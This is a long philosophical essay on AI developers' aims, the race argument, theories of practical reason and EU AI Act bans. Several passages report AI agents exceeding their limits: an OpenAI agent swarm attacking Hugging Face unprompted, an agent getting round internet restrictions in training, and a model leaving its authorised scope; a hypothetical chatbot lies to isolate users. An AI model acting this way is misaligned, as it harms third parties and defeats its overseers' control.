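Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives two reasons for building AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that he was a biologist looking for better treatments and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the fastest route to them. In this he resembles the researcher who works on AGI because her brother is ill. He gives a different reason for founding Anthropic, arguing that a careful company can make AI less dangerous than it would otherwise be, because other developers will copy its safeguards.

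He calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which treats building AI as a means.

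Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its founders used to say they would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. A scientist could pursue solving intelligence as an end in itself, but this plan makes it a means of solving other problems.

In his 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wants everyone to have a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with using superintelligence centrally to automate valuable work. Meta leaves the final ends to its users, so its product might serve Ebenezer, the man obsessed with money, just as it would serve anyone else. But Meta has still made a judgement about ends, namely that it is good for people to have much more power to get whatever they want.

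Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" in late 2025. He wants very capable systems that work within limits and serve people, for example in medical diagnosis and clean energy, and he rejects the idea of a race to AGI. His aim is more specific than the others, so it is easier to check. A hospital, for example, can ask whether better diagnosis requires superintelligence or only a narrower system.

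Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, call companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments" that steer attention towards some abilities and help to justify existing business models. OpenAI compares machines with people at economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind compares them at most cognitive tasks. A mission can also be politically useful, because a company that says only that it aims to benefit humanity gives critics little to oppose until it says what it will build.

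None of the five companies presents advanced AI as worth having for its own sake, but some of the people who develop it come closer to doing so. In a 2015 *New Yorker* article, Nick Bostrom asks the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, why he does research that he expects governments to misuse. Hinton answers that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth is that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Someone can feel this and also want to cure disease. We could learn which motive mattered more only by seeing what they did if the discovery turned out to be useless for medicine, or if someone else was about to make it.

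### If others will build it anyway

The most influential argument for building AI as a means starts from the premise that someone will build it, whether or not that is a good idea. *Not for Private Gain* quotes a 2015 email in which Sam Altman wrote that people almost certainly couldn't stop humanity from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic makes a similar case in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values it wants its AI to have. It argues there that powerful AI is coming regardless, so developers who focus on safety should build it, as Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) reports.

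The argument has two premises:

1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. The world will be safer if we build it too.

Someone who wishes that nobody would ever build AGI could accept both and still start an AI company. Their end would be to reduce the danger. Most critics of AI companies share that end but dispute whether building AGI serves it.

Some invented numbers show what the second premise requires. Suppose that Tarn has not yet entered the race, and that its rivals alone would create a 10% risk of catastrophe. If Tarn joins, it has a 40% chance of leading, and its greater care would keep the risk to 5%. Otherwise a rival leads, and the risk is 12%, because the extra competition leaves the rivals less time for testing. The total risk if Tarn joins is

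0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 12% = 9.2%

This is lower than 10%, so Tarn should join if reducing the risk is all that matters. But if competition raises the rivals' risk to 14%, the total is 10.4%, and joining makes things worse. Joining lowers the total risk only if the risk when rivals lead is below about 13.3%.

| | Risk if Tarn leads | Risk if a rival leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn stays out | – | 10% | 10% |
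| Tarn joins | 5% | 12% | 9.2% |
| Tarn joins and competition is fiercer | 5% | 14% | 10.4% |
| Tarn joins but is less careful than it thinks | 8% | 12% | 10.4% |
| Tarn joins and rivals copy its safeguards | 5% | 8% | 6.8% |

The case for joining is fragile. If Tarn's own risk is 7% instead of 5%, the advantage disappears, and nobody can measure such risks to within two percentage points. Tarn's founders also have an obvious motive to believe they would be more careful than everyone else.

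Amodei rightly objects to people who treat AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on what developers do. The last row of the table represents what he hopes for. But he also admits that a company can raise standards more effectively if it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The argument therefore depends on whether the higher standards make rivals safer by more than the extra speed makes them dangerous.

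Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the exchange is worthwhile. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which draws other companies into both races, and he considers even Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can raise standards to some extent from second place. If so, Anthropic doesn't strictly need to lead, though it may still need to be close.

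### What the sum leaves out

The table compares joining only with staying out and doing nothing. Tarn could instead spend its money on safety research that its rivals would use, on testing their models, or on lobbying for limits that would apply to everybody. If this spending reduced the rivals' risk from 10% to 9%, it would be better than joining. An alternative that isn't enough to make AI safe can still do more good than another competitor would, so OpenAI's claim that advocacy is insufficient doesn't settle the matter.

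The calculation also assumes that the rivals will go ahead. Suppose four companies are each building AGI only because the other three are. Each is right about the others, yet all four would prefer that everyone stop. They need an agreement they can verify, and until they have tried to get one, "others will do it anyway" is partly a prediction about what they themselves will do. The argument from rivals therefore gives a company as much reason to seek an agreement as to build.

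Amodei wants companies and governments to coordinate on a slower pace, but he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks safe development is possible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If he would, then he builds AI mainly because others will. Mowshowitz expects him to say no, which would mean that he thinks AI is worth building even without rivals. He should then explain why its benefits justify its dangers.

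Those benefits don't appear in the table either. Someone who thought Tarn would bring cures forward by five years might accept a total risk slightly above 10%. But a race could make a catastrophe happen sooner as well as make it more likely, which would leave everyone less time to prepare.

The calculation also leaves out responsibility. If Tarn joins, 2 of the 9.2 percentage points come from the chance that Tarn itself causes the catastrophe, a chance that falls to zero if it stays out. Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs work and hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Adding up the consequences seems to favour accepting. Williams objected that this leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. People disagree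 about how much weight this responsibility deserves when the stakes are very high. But it would be odd if a company could excuse any danger it created by naming a competitor who would have created a greater one.

Finally, entering a race changes a company. John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it buys and then come to want it for itself. A developer that takes on investors and thousands of staff may likewise come to protect its place at the frontier for its own sake. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 it had concluded that it must become "an enduring company", and that its mission was a continuous objective rather than to build any single system. There may be good reasons for that view, but a company whose mission is never complete never reaches a point where building has served its purpose and can stop.

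### What researchers used to praise

We can compare the missions with what people in the field treat as important. The best-known study of those priorities is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), in which Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, drawn from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. The team read the papers line by line and recorded how the authors justified their projects, which qualities they praised, whether they mentioned possible harms, and who employed and funded them.

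"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" (2022) identified 59 values in 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. The most common were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, novelty and building on past work. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed any potential for harm. The papers' ties to large technology companies grew between the two periods.

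These results suggest that many researchers treated better performance as a goal that needed no further defence, but they don't show that it was a final end. Someone who writes a paper about a faster training algorithm may care deeply about medicine and see no reason to mention it, just as a bridge engineer can publish on steel fatigue without explaining why bridges are useful. The figures also predate 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, so the 1% can't be applied to later papers. But an author who adds a paragraph because a conference requires it hasn't necessarily changed her priorities.

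More recent work examines the industry's public promises instead of research papers. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) studied statements and documents from leading promoters of AGI. He argues that these promoters promise to transform civilisation but set no definite date, which makes the promises nearly impossible to check now but keeps attracting money and attention. If he is right, a stated aim can itself be a means, because a company may announce that it will build AGI partly to raise money for whatever it builds next.

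His study is a theoretical reading of public texts, so it can show what purposes the promises serve but not whether the people who make them believe them. An honest doctor raising money for a hospital also benefits when her appeal moves donors. To find out what a company values, we need cases where following its professed aim required a sacrifice.

### The promises and pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

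This rule follows the argument from rivals, and the Tarn example shows how a company could adopt it without changing its aim. Suppose that pausing would cut Tarn's chance of leading from 40% to 20% while its rivals raced on at a 12% risk. Even if the pause made Tarn's own system perfectly safe, the total risk would be 0.8 × 12% = 9.6%, which is more than the 9.2% without a pause. But the old promise mattered most when rivals were close, because a company is most tempted to go on without safeguards then. Someone who suspects that Anthropic now values its position for its own sake would have predicted the same change, so the rule fits both explanations as long as rivals are close.

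In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He said he was convinced because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access like that of employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

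Amodei changed his view of the right pace for AI development but kept the aim of building powerful AI. His reasoning was instrumental throughout. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones, but that researchers could now use the time. He also said explicitly that pacing didn't mean halting training, and that a coordinated slowdown could preserve companies' commercial advantage and the United States' lead, since developers that slow down equally keep their relative positions.

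At the end of November, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed the first stage of training its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and the company needed better security and alignment first. Dozens of engineers moved to safety work, and more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

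OpenAI's pauses came after things had gone wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, it put a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September an agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with testing and any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

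These decisions were costly, but they concerned method and timing. OpenAI set a condition for resuming and did not say it had stopped wanting to build AGI. The decisions are also weaker evidence of its final ends than we might hope, because even a company that cared only about profit would have reason to hold back a model that might attack other people's computers. The victims could sue, and customers could leave.

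A later proposal comes closer to a change of aim. UA.News reports that, hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and Brockman suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Unlike a speed limit, which affects when a system arrives, a cap would rule some systems out. If OpenAI adopted one, it could keep its mission of benefiting humanity, but its research target would change, and the mission would become a reason not to build some systems.

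Even this would not go far enough for some critics. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders: "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Amodei could agree with that and still oppose the bill, because he thinks developers can learn to control very powerful systems. If that is where they differ, they disagree about facts and about who should bear the risk of being wrong, though both would count losing control as a disaster.

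### Whether to believe them

Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions to Amodei's September essay that ranged from calling it a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public to saying that slowing down was nowhere near enough. Romero chose to take Amodei at his word, because he thought the proposal had weaknesses even if it was sincere. This is often sensible, because if slowing down would make people safer, it would do so even if the person who suggested it also hoped to sell shares.

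A company's motives matter more when we have to rely on what it will do later. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it decided that safe development was impossible, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how it would find this out. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival has more definite conditions, but OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether the rival was careful enough to deserve help. Such promises are better evidence when outsiders can check them. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but reports that neither has given them the full access an employee has, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

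What a company gives up is also evidence of its aims. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of 14 days, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This isn't hypocrisy, because a company loses ground only if it waits alone, and someone can likewise favour higher taxes without sending the government extra money. But the 14-day wait gives a rough idea of how much ground Anthropic is prepared to lose when its rivals don't have to wait.

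A mission statement may have legal force, but it is only evidence of a company's aim, as are its budgets and hiring. The evidence from 2026 fits companies that want AI to go well, want to stay near the front of the field, and have mostly avoided choosing between the two. Many people are like this about their careers and families, and may not know which they would put first until they have to choose.

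Tarn's directors can ask themselves this question without waiting for a crisis. Suppose they learned that their closest rival was just as careful as Tarn, would share the benefits just as widely, and would finish a year earlier. If they wanted to be first only to make the technology safe and get people their cures, they should be relieved, and they might offer to help. They probably wanted to win if they are instead disappointed and start looking for faults in the rival's safety tests.

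## Whether an aim can be wrong without being irrational

Rudd, the sole owner of Tarn's rival, wants to build superintelligence first. He has read the evidence about the dangers and accepts it. He thinks there is a 5% chance that his company will kill a great many strangers, and he has taken every step he believes winning requires. His beliefs are true and his intentions are consistent, but he doesn't care what happens to strangers. Most people would say it is wrong of him to aim to win despite that risk. It is less clear whether calling it wrong also means saying that he has a reason to stop.

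The difficulty is that three plausible claims conflict in his case:

1. Rudd's aim is wrong, whatever he wants.
2. If an aim is wrong, the person who has it has a reason to give it up.
3. A person has a reason to do something only if it connects with something he already cares about.

Suppose nothing Rudd cares about counts against racing. If reasons depend on what a person cares about, he has no reason to stop. But he does have one if his aim is wrong and wrongness always brings a reason with it, a view philosophers call *moral rationalism*. Few philosophers want to say that Rudd's aim is fine, so most give up either moral rationalism or the claim that reasons depend on what a person cares about.

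### Foot on etiquette

Philippa Foot gave up moral rationalism in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972). Kant's followers notice that we don't withdraw a moral "should" when someone says he doesn't want to comply. They infer that moral commands are categorical and give everyone a reason to obey.

Foot pointed out that etiquette works in the same way. Her example is the rule that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person. Hauptli (2013), in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, quotes her remark that the rule still applies to someone who has good reasons for ignoring "this piece of nonsense". Similarly, a club secretary who tells a member not to take women into the smoking room won't withdraw the statement on learning that the member is about to resign, even though the member may have no reason to obey.

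A Kantian can answer that morality has a binding force that etiquette lacks, but Foot doubted that anyone could say what this force is. Parents and teachers insist on moral rules more strictly than on etiquette, which would explain why we feel that we must obey them. She compared this feeling to feeling as if one is falling, which people can do without moving downwards. Foot concluded that a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". On this view Rudd's aim is wrong, but he may be right that he has no reason to care.

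This seems to make morality optional. Foot replied that Kant had too low an opinion of hypothetical imperatives because he thought that people who aren't acting from duty are always pursuing their own pleasure. A man may simply care about other people's suffering and want to relieve it, which gives him a reason to help that is neither selfish nor dependent on a categorical imperative. She also pointed to the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, where only the citizens' devotion to their city kept the German army out. They could all have lacked that devotion, but this thought didn't weaken them. Krishna asks whether a system that depends so much on individual motives deserves to be called a morality. It probably does among people who share the devotion, but Rudd is more like the German army, which didn't share it.

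Her argument also shows less than she wanted, because it establishes only that a rule can apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to follow it, not that moral rules are like this. Perhaps the rule about invitations gives no reason because hardly anything depends on it, whereas strangers' lives depend on the rule against endangering them. Foot could answer that their lives give Rudd a reason only if he cares about them. She accepted that someone who doesn't care about the general good will say that he has no reason not to steal (*In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*). But this answer relies on a desire-based theory of reasons, which the comparison with etiquette doesn't support.

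### Why she changed her mind

Foot later agreed that this was where she had gone wrong. In "Does Moral Subjectivism Rest on a Mistake?", quoted in the online discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she says that her earlier view of reasons had been roughly Hume's, and that she had simply assumed that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person wants. She accepted her critics' complaint that she had made right and wrong objective but then let subjectivity back in when she discussed what it is rational to do. According to Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives article for teachers* (2021), she also rejected the comparison with etiquette.

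Foot's new view, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), starts from living things in general. An oak with shallow roots is defective, because oaks need deep roots to stay upright. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective too. Human beings need to be able to trust one another, so a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him has a defect of will. Foot no longer treated rationality as a separate standard that morality has to meet. She thought reasoning well about what to do includes responding to other people's claims, just as it includes looking after one's own future. Warren Quinn, who invented the man with the radios, had influenced her by asking why rationality should matter so much to us if any shameful act could be rational so long as it served our desires.

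The later Foot can therefore say that Rudd reasons badly. John McDowell raised a difficulty for such views by imagining a wolf that acquires the power to reason. The wolf learns that wolves need to hunt together and asks why *he* should help, since he could eat without helping. Rudd might agree that people in general need to restrain themselves and ask the same question. Foot can reply that Rudd is assuming, without a good argument, that only a benefit to himself could answer the question. The reply is fair, but it doesn't give Rudd an argument for the opposite view. Foot's claim that Rudd is missing a reason rests, like Parfit's claim about future agony, on a conviction that the other side doesn't share.

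### Petrol, gin and the army

Bernard Williams kept the link between reasons and motives, and worked it out more carefully than Foot had. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), he says that a man who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. If he drinks it, he acts rationally given his false belief. So people can be wrong about their reasons, and can have reasons they don't know about.

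Williams also had a broad idea of motives, which included desires, loyalties, emotional reactions, long-term projects and habits of judging things good or bad. Deliberation includes ranking these when they conflict, finding a way to satisfy several of them, and imagining an outcome vividly enough to stop wanting it. His considered view was that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to do it. He called such reasons *internal*, as opposed to *external* reasons, which people would have whatever their motives.

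To test whether there are any external reasons, he used Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Suppose nothing he cares about could lead him to enlist, and the family still says that there is a reason for him to do so. Williams argued roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason, people must sometimes be able to act because of it.
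2. Owen would have to acquire a new motive to act on this reason, since at present he has none.
3. For the reason to be real, he must be able to acquire that motive by deliberating correctly. A rousing speech that merely swept him along wouldn't do.
4. Deliberation has to start from motives he already has.
5. If it could lead from those motives to enlisting, the reason was internal all along, and if it couldn't, he has no way to reach the new motive by reasoning.

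Williams concluded that claims about external reasons are false, confused or a misleading way of saying something else. In his view, critics can still tell a man that he is cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, or that everyone would be better off if he changed. But if they add that he has a reason to change, while admitting that nothing in him could lead him to it, they suggest that he is irrational. Williams called that suggestion "bluff". He thought an egoist's fault is usually something other than irrationality.

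Rudd may still have a reason to stop. Williams pointed out that we rarely know that someone has no relevant motive. When a sick man says he has no interest in his health, we may still tell him he has reason to take his medicine, because we suspect that he does want to be well. Rudd may want the respect of his old teachers, or have a sister in a city that an engineered disease would reach first. He might lose interest in the race after a week in a hospital during an epidemic. Williams saw no fixed boundary between reasoning and a change of heart, so on his account it can be unclear what reasons a person has, and a critic may be rash to claim either that Rudd has no reason to stop or that he must have one.

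### Korsgaard's reply

Christine Korsgaard answered Williams in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986) by separating two doubts about reason's role in action. The first is about which principles, if any, reason gives us, and the second is about whether reason could move anyone to act. Hume and Williams seem to base the first doubt on the second, arguing that because reason alone can't move us, it can't require anything beyond what our desires support. Korsgaard argued that the doubt about motivation has no force unless the doubt about principles is already justified.

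She agreed with Williams that a reason must be able to move people, but only *insofar as they are rational*. Rage, grief, depression or illness can stop people from responding to reasons they have. Someone in despair may want his pain to end, know that a short walk to the chemist would end it, and still stay in his chair. Nobody would conclude that he has no reason to go. So Rudd's indifference can't by itself show that the danger to strangers gives him no reason.

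Korsgaard then turned to what counts as sound deliberation. Suppose reason includes a principle that other people's lives must limit what we do. Anyone who deliberated soundly would apply it, whatever motives he began with, so Rudd could decide to stop by deliberating soundly. In Williams's own terms, he would have an internal reason to stop. To rule this out, Williams needs to show there is no such principle, but in his argument about motivation he assumes there isn't one. He later described Kant's view as a limiting case of his own.

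This is a good reply to anyone who thinks facts about motivation settle the matter, but it only removes an objection to Kantian principles and doesn't establish any of them. Korsgaard still has to show that sound reasoning includes concern for strangers. Neither her later arguments nor Gewirth's show that a consistent person who doesn't care about others has made a mistake in reasoning.

### Blame without reasons

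Moral rationalists have another argument, which starts from the way we blame people:

1. Rudd deserves blame for racing.
2. To blame someone is to imply that he had good enough reason not to do what he did.
3. So Rudd had good enough reason not to race.

Stephen Darwall defends the second premise in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). It would be very odd to tell Rudd, "What you did was unforgivable, though you had no reason not to do it." Michael Smith made a related argument against Foot in *The Moral Problem* (1994): we disapprove of people when we were entitled to expect better of them, and we expect better because they are rational agents, whatever they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot* observes that Foot agrees with Smith that not all claims about reasons can be hypothetical imperatives.

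In 1972 she would have rejected the second premise, and T. M. Scanlon's account of blame suggests how. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon argues that blaming a person means judging that his attitudes have damaged his relationship with others, and changing your attitude toward him accordingly. If you learn that a friend has been making cruel jokes about you at parties, you may stop confiding in him. You don't have to find out first whether anything he cared about gave him a reason to keep quiet. Rudd's staff and neighbours could blame him in this way for how little their lives mean to him.

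Williams was more inclined to doubt the first premise. In "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame" (1989), he accepted that blame usually implies that the person had a reason to act differently. He thought the prospect of blame often creates that reason, because most people want to be respected by those they respect. If Rudd wants nobody's respect, blame can't create this reason, and Williams thought we would do better to regard such a person as hopeless or dangerous.

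The odd sentence about Rudd is weaker evidence than it looks, because "You had no reason not to do it" sounds like an excuse, and neither Foot nor Williams is excusing him. "What you did was unforgivable, and nothing you cared about would have stopped you" doesn't sound odd.

Scanlon gives the rationalist a better argument against Williams in *What We Owe to Each Other*. Williams allows us to call a man cruel or inconsiderate. But an inconsiderate person fails to give weight to things he should, such as other people's feelings. So anyone who calls him inconsiderate seems to think that those feelings are reasons he is missing. Williams could reply that the critic is only describing a lack of concern that she dislikes. That seems too weak for Rudd's case, because people who condemn him think that the danger to strangers would count against his project even if they themselves stopped minding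 it.

### What "rational" means

Some of this disagreement is about words. Scanlon calls a person irrational only for failing to respond to what that person judges to be a reason. On this definition, someone can overlook a very strong reason without being irrational. Rudd doesn't think the strangers' deaths count against his plan, so ignoring them isn't irrational, though it is a serious mistake. The philosophers in this dispute would describe him as follows.

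| | Is Rudd's aim wrong? | Has he a reason to stop? | Is he irrational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot in 1972 | Yes | Only if he cares about something that racing threatens | No |
| Williams | It may be cruel or selfish | Only if deliberation from his motives could lead him to stop | No |
| Scanlon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Korsgaard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foot in 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the sense that he reasons badly about what to do |

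Scanlon and the later Foot disagree mostly about how to use the word "irrational". But Williams and Scanlon agree that Rudd isn't irrational and still disagree about whether he has a reason to stop, which no definition of "rational" would settle.

Ordinary speakers have another word for Rudd's fault, "unreasonable". Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) compared how people use "rational" and "reasonable" in *Folk standards of sound judgment*. In one study, 239 online workers wrote down the first three words that came to mind for people who behave rationally and for people who behave reasonably. Both lists included calm and intelligent, but participants more often linked being rational with logic and suppressing emotion, and being reasonable with honesty, kindness and fairness.

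The team also examined more than five billion words of English-language news from 2010 to 2017. Raters who didn't know the hypothesis sorted the 100 nouns that most often followed "rational" and the 100 that most often followed "reasonable". They classed 33% of the nouns after "rational" as being about the individual, such as "self", compared with 6% of those after "reasonable". They classed 4% of the nouns after "rational" as being about circumstances or other people, such as "precaution", compared with 40% of those after "reasonable". The researchers found similar patterns in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian.

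Thirteen experiments tested whether the words "rational" and "reasonable" affect what people expect and do. In one, 387 participants considered a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Of these participants, 190 expected a rational person to cooperate and 303 expected a reasonable person to. In another experiment, 1,116 people recalled something rational or something reasonable they had done before dividing $10 with a stranger. Those who had recalled a reasonable act offered $4.28 on average, and the others offered $3.96. When choosing agents for a negotiation or dispute, participants tended to prefer a rational one for themselves and a reasonable one for the other side.

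Grossmann and colleagues also ran tests in Pakistan with bankers, street merchants and villagers who live mostly by barter. Overall, these participants expected reasonable people to share more than rational people, though the difference was small and uncertain among the bankers. Most of the effects were modest, and dividing $10 is very different from risking thousands of lives. But the results suggest that if a critic calls Rudd irrational, many people will take her to mean that he is bad at getting what he wants. That is false, and he can refute it by pointing to his progress. If she calls him unreasonable, they are more likely to understand her. John Rawls drew much the same distinction in political philosophy. He thought people could pursue their own ends rationally and still be unwilling to live with others on fair terms.

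### What surveys can settle

Philosophers are divided. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer to a question, and two of the questions are relevant to Rudd.

| Question | Answers | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Practical reason | Aristotelian 39%, Humean 31%, Kantian 19%, other 22% | 888 |
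| Moral realism | Realist 62%, anti-realist 26%, other 13% | 1,719 |

The Humean answer on practical reason covers views that tie reasons to desires. A philosopher can consistently give that answer and be a moral realist, as Foot might have done in 1972, but these totals don't show how many did. The survey also didn't ask whether a person always has a reason to avoid doing wrong, which is where Foot's earlier view and moral rationalism disagree. Its question on "moral motivation" was about whether a person who judges an act wrong must be at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. 41% chose internalism, the view that they must be, and 39% chose externalism, the view that they need not be. Rudd's case might fit either view, since he may not judge his own aim wrong.

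Surveys like these can show what people mean by a word and which views have serious support. They make it hard to dismiss Humeans as cranks, or to claim that everyone accepts their view. But they can't show whether Rudd has a reason to stop, just as a study of old books could show that English speakers used to call whales fish, but not that whales were fish. A large majority would be some evidence if philosophers reliably moved towards the truth, but nobody has shown that they do, and no view of practical reason has a majority.

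### What to say to Rudd

A critic can begin by looking for something Rudd cares about. Foot, Williams and Korsgaard would all agree that he has a reason to stop if losing control of his system would kill him too, or destroy a company he is proud of. Starting by accusing him of contradiction would be a mistake, because he hasn't contradicted himself and can show it.

If she finds nothing, she can still tell him that his aim is wrong. A moral rationalist would add that he has a reason to stop, even knowing that he will ignore it. A follower of Williams would not. This difference is unlikely to matter to Rudd, but it may matter to an engineer deciding whether to work for him. If he has overlooked a reason, the engineer can keep hoping to convince him, but if he has nothing to reason from, she would be unwise to take the job to change his mind.

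Blame has a point in either case. Rudd, unlike a storm or a wolf, understands what he is doing and to whom. Even if he can't be shamed, people who blame him may refuse to lend him money, work for him or give him prizes, and other developers who want those people's respect will notice.

When argument fails, only pressure is left, whichever philosopher is right, because a reason that Rudd ignores protects nobody. If a customer threatens to cancel a large contract unless Rudd runs his safety tests, even Williams would agree that Rudd has a reason to run them, because he needs the money to win. The rationalist can say that Rudd already had reason to run the tests. Williams can't, but he can still say that everyone else has good reason to make Rudd run them. Rudd also can't build a superintelligence by himself. An argument that means nothing to him may persuade the two hundred people whose work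 he needs, since most of them probably do care about strangers.

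## Whether others may prescribe a developer's aims

Rudd's customers can go elsewhere and his engineers can resign, but only a government can order him to stop. What it would be ordering depends on how it wrote the law. A legislature worried about the race to superintelligence might consider three laws:

- Developers must use their resources for the benefit of the public.
- Nobody may build a superintelligence.
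- Developers must test every model for dangerous capabilities before they release it.

The public benefit law requires an aim, the ban on superintelligence forbids one, and the testing law regulates a method. We can usually tell a rule about methods from a ban by asking whether a developer could obey the rule and still get what it wants. Rudd could run every test and still win the race, though perhaps later than he hoped, but he couldn't win it while obeying the ban. Under the public benefit law, he would have to pursue the required aim but could work out for himself whether superintelligence would serve it.

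None of these laws forbids people to want something. Rudd could obey the ban and still want superintelligence. Forbidding an aim here means forbidding people to act on it, and a strict enough rule about methods can have the same effect. If developers had to prove before training a model that it could never hurt anybody, none of them would be able to, so the rule would in effect ban training.

### Objective or effect

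Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act now bans ten practices, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour by making it harder for them to make an informed decision. For the ban to apply, the system must also lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Each ban applies only when a system meets all of its conditions, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

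Suppose Tarn sells a companion chatbot that tells lonely users their families are stealing from them, so that they cut off their relatives and talk to the chatbot instead. If Tarn designed it to do this, Tarn has the forbidden objective. If Tarn only trained it to keep people talking and the chatbot picked up the lie along the way, Tarn can't defend itself just by saying it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough to meet that condition. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm either. But if Tarn designed the chatbot to deceive people and did it so clumsily that nobody was likely to believe it, the ban probably wouldn't apply. A bad objective is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for breaking this rule.

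Some of the other bans depend more on purpose. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only when strictly necessary for certain objectives, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a listed serious crime. A search for a pickpocket might use the same cameras and software, but it isn't a permitted objective. Legislators have ranked aims here, but they are the aims of the state's own officers, which a government has more right to rank than those of its citizens.

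The two newest bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). They cover AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Under both bans, a company may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make such images. It also may not sell one that lacks reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without much technical work. A user breaks either ban only by using a system in order to make such images.

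An app advertised as a way to undress photographs of classmates would be illegal, but so would a general image editor that did the same thing on request because its makers had neglected to add safeguards. Regulators also don't have to guess at motives, because the Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the company describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

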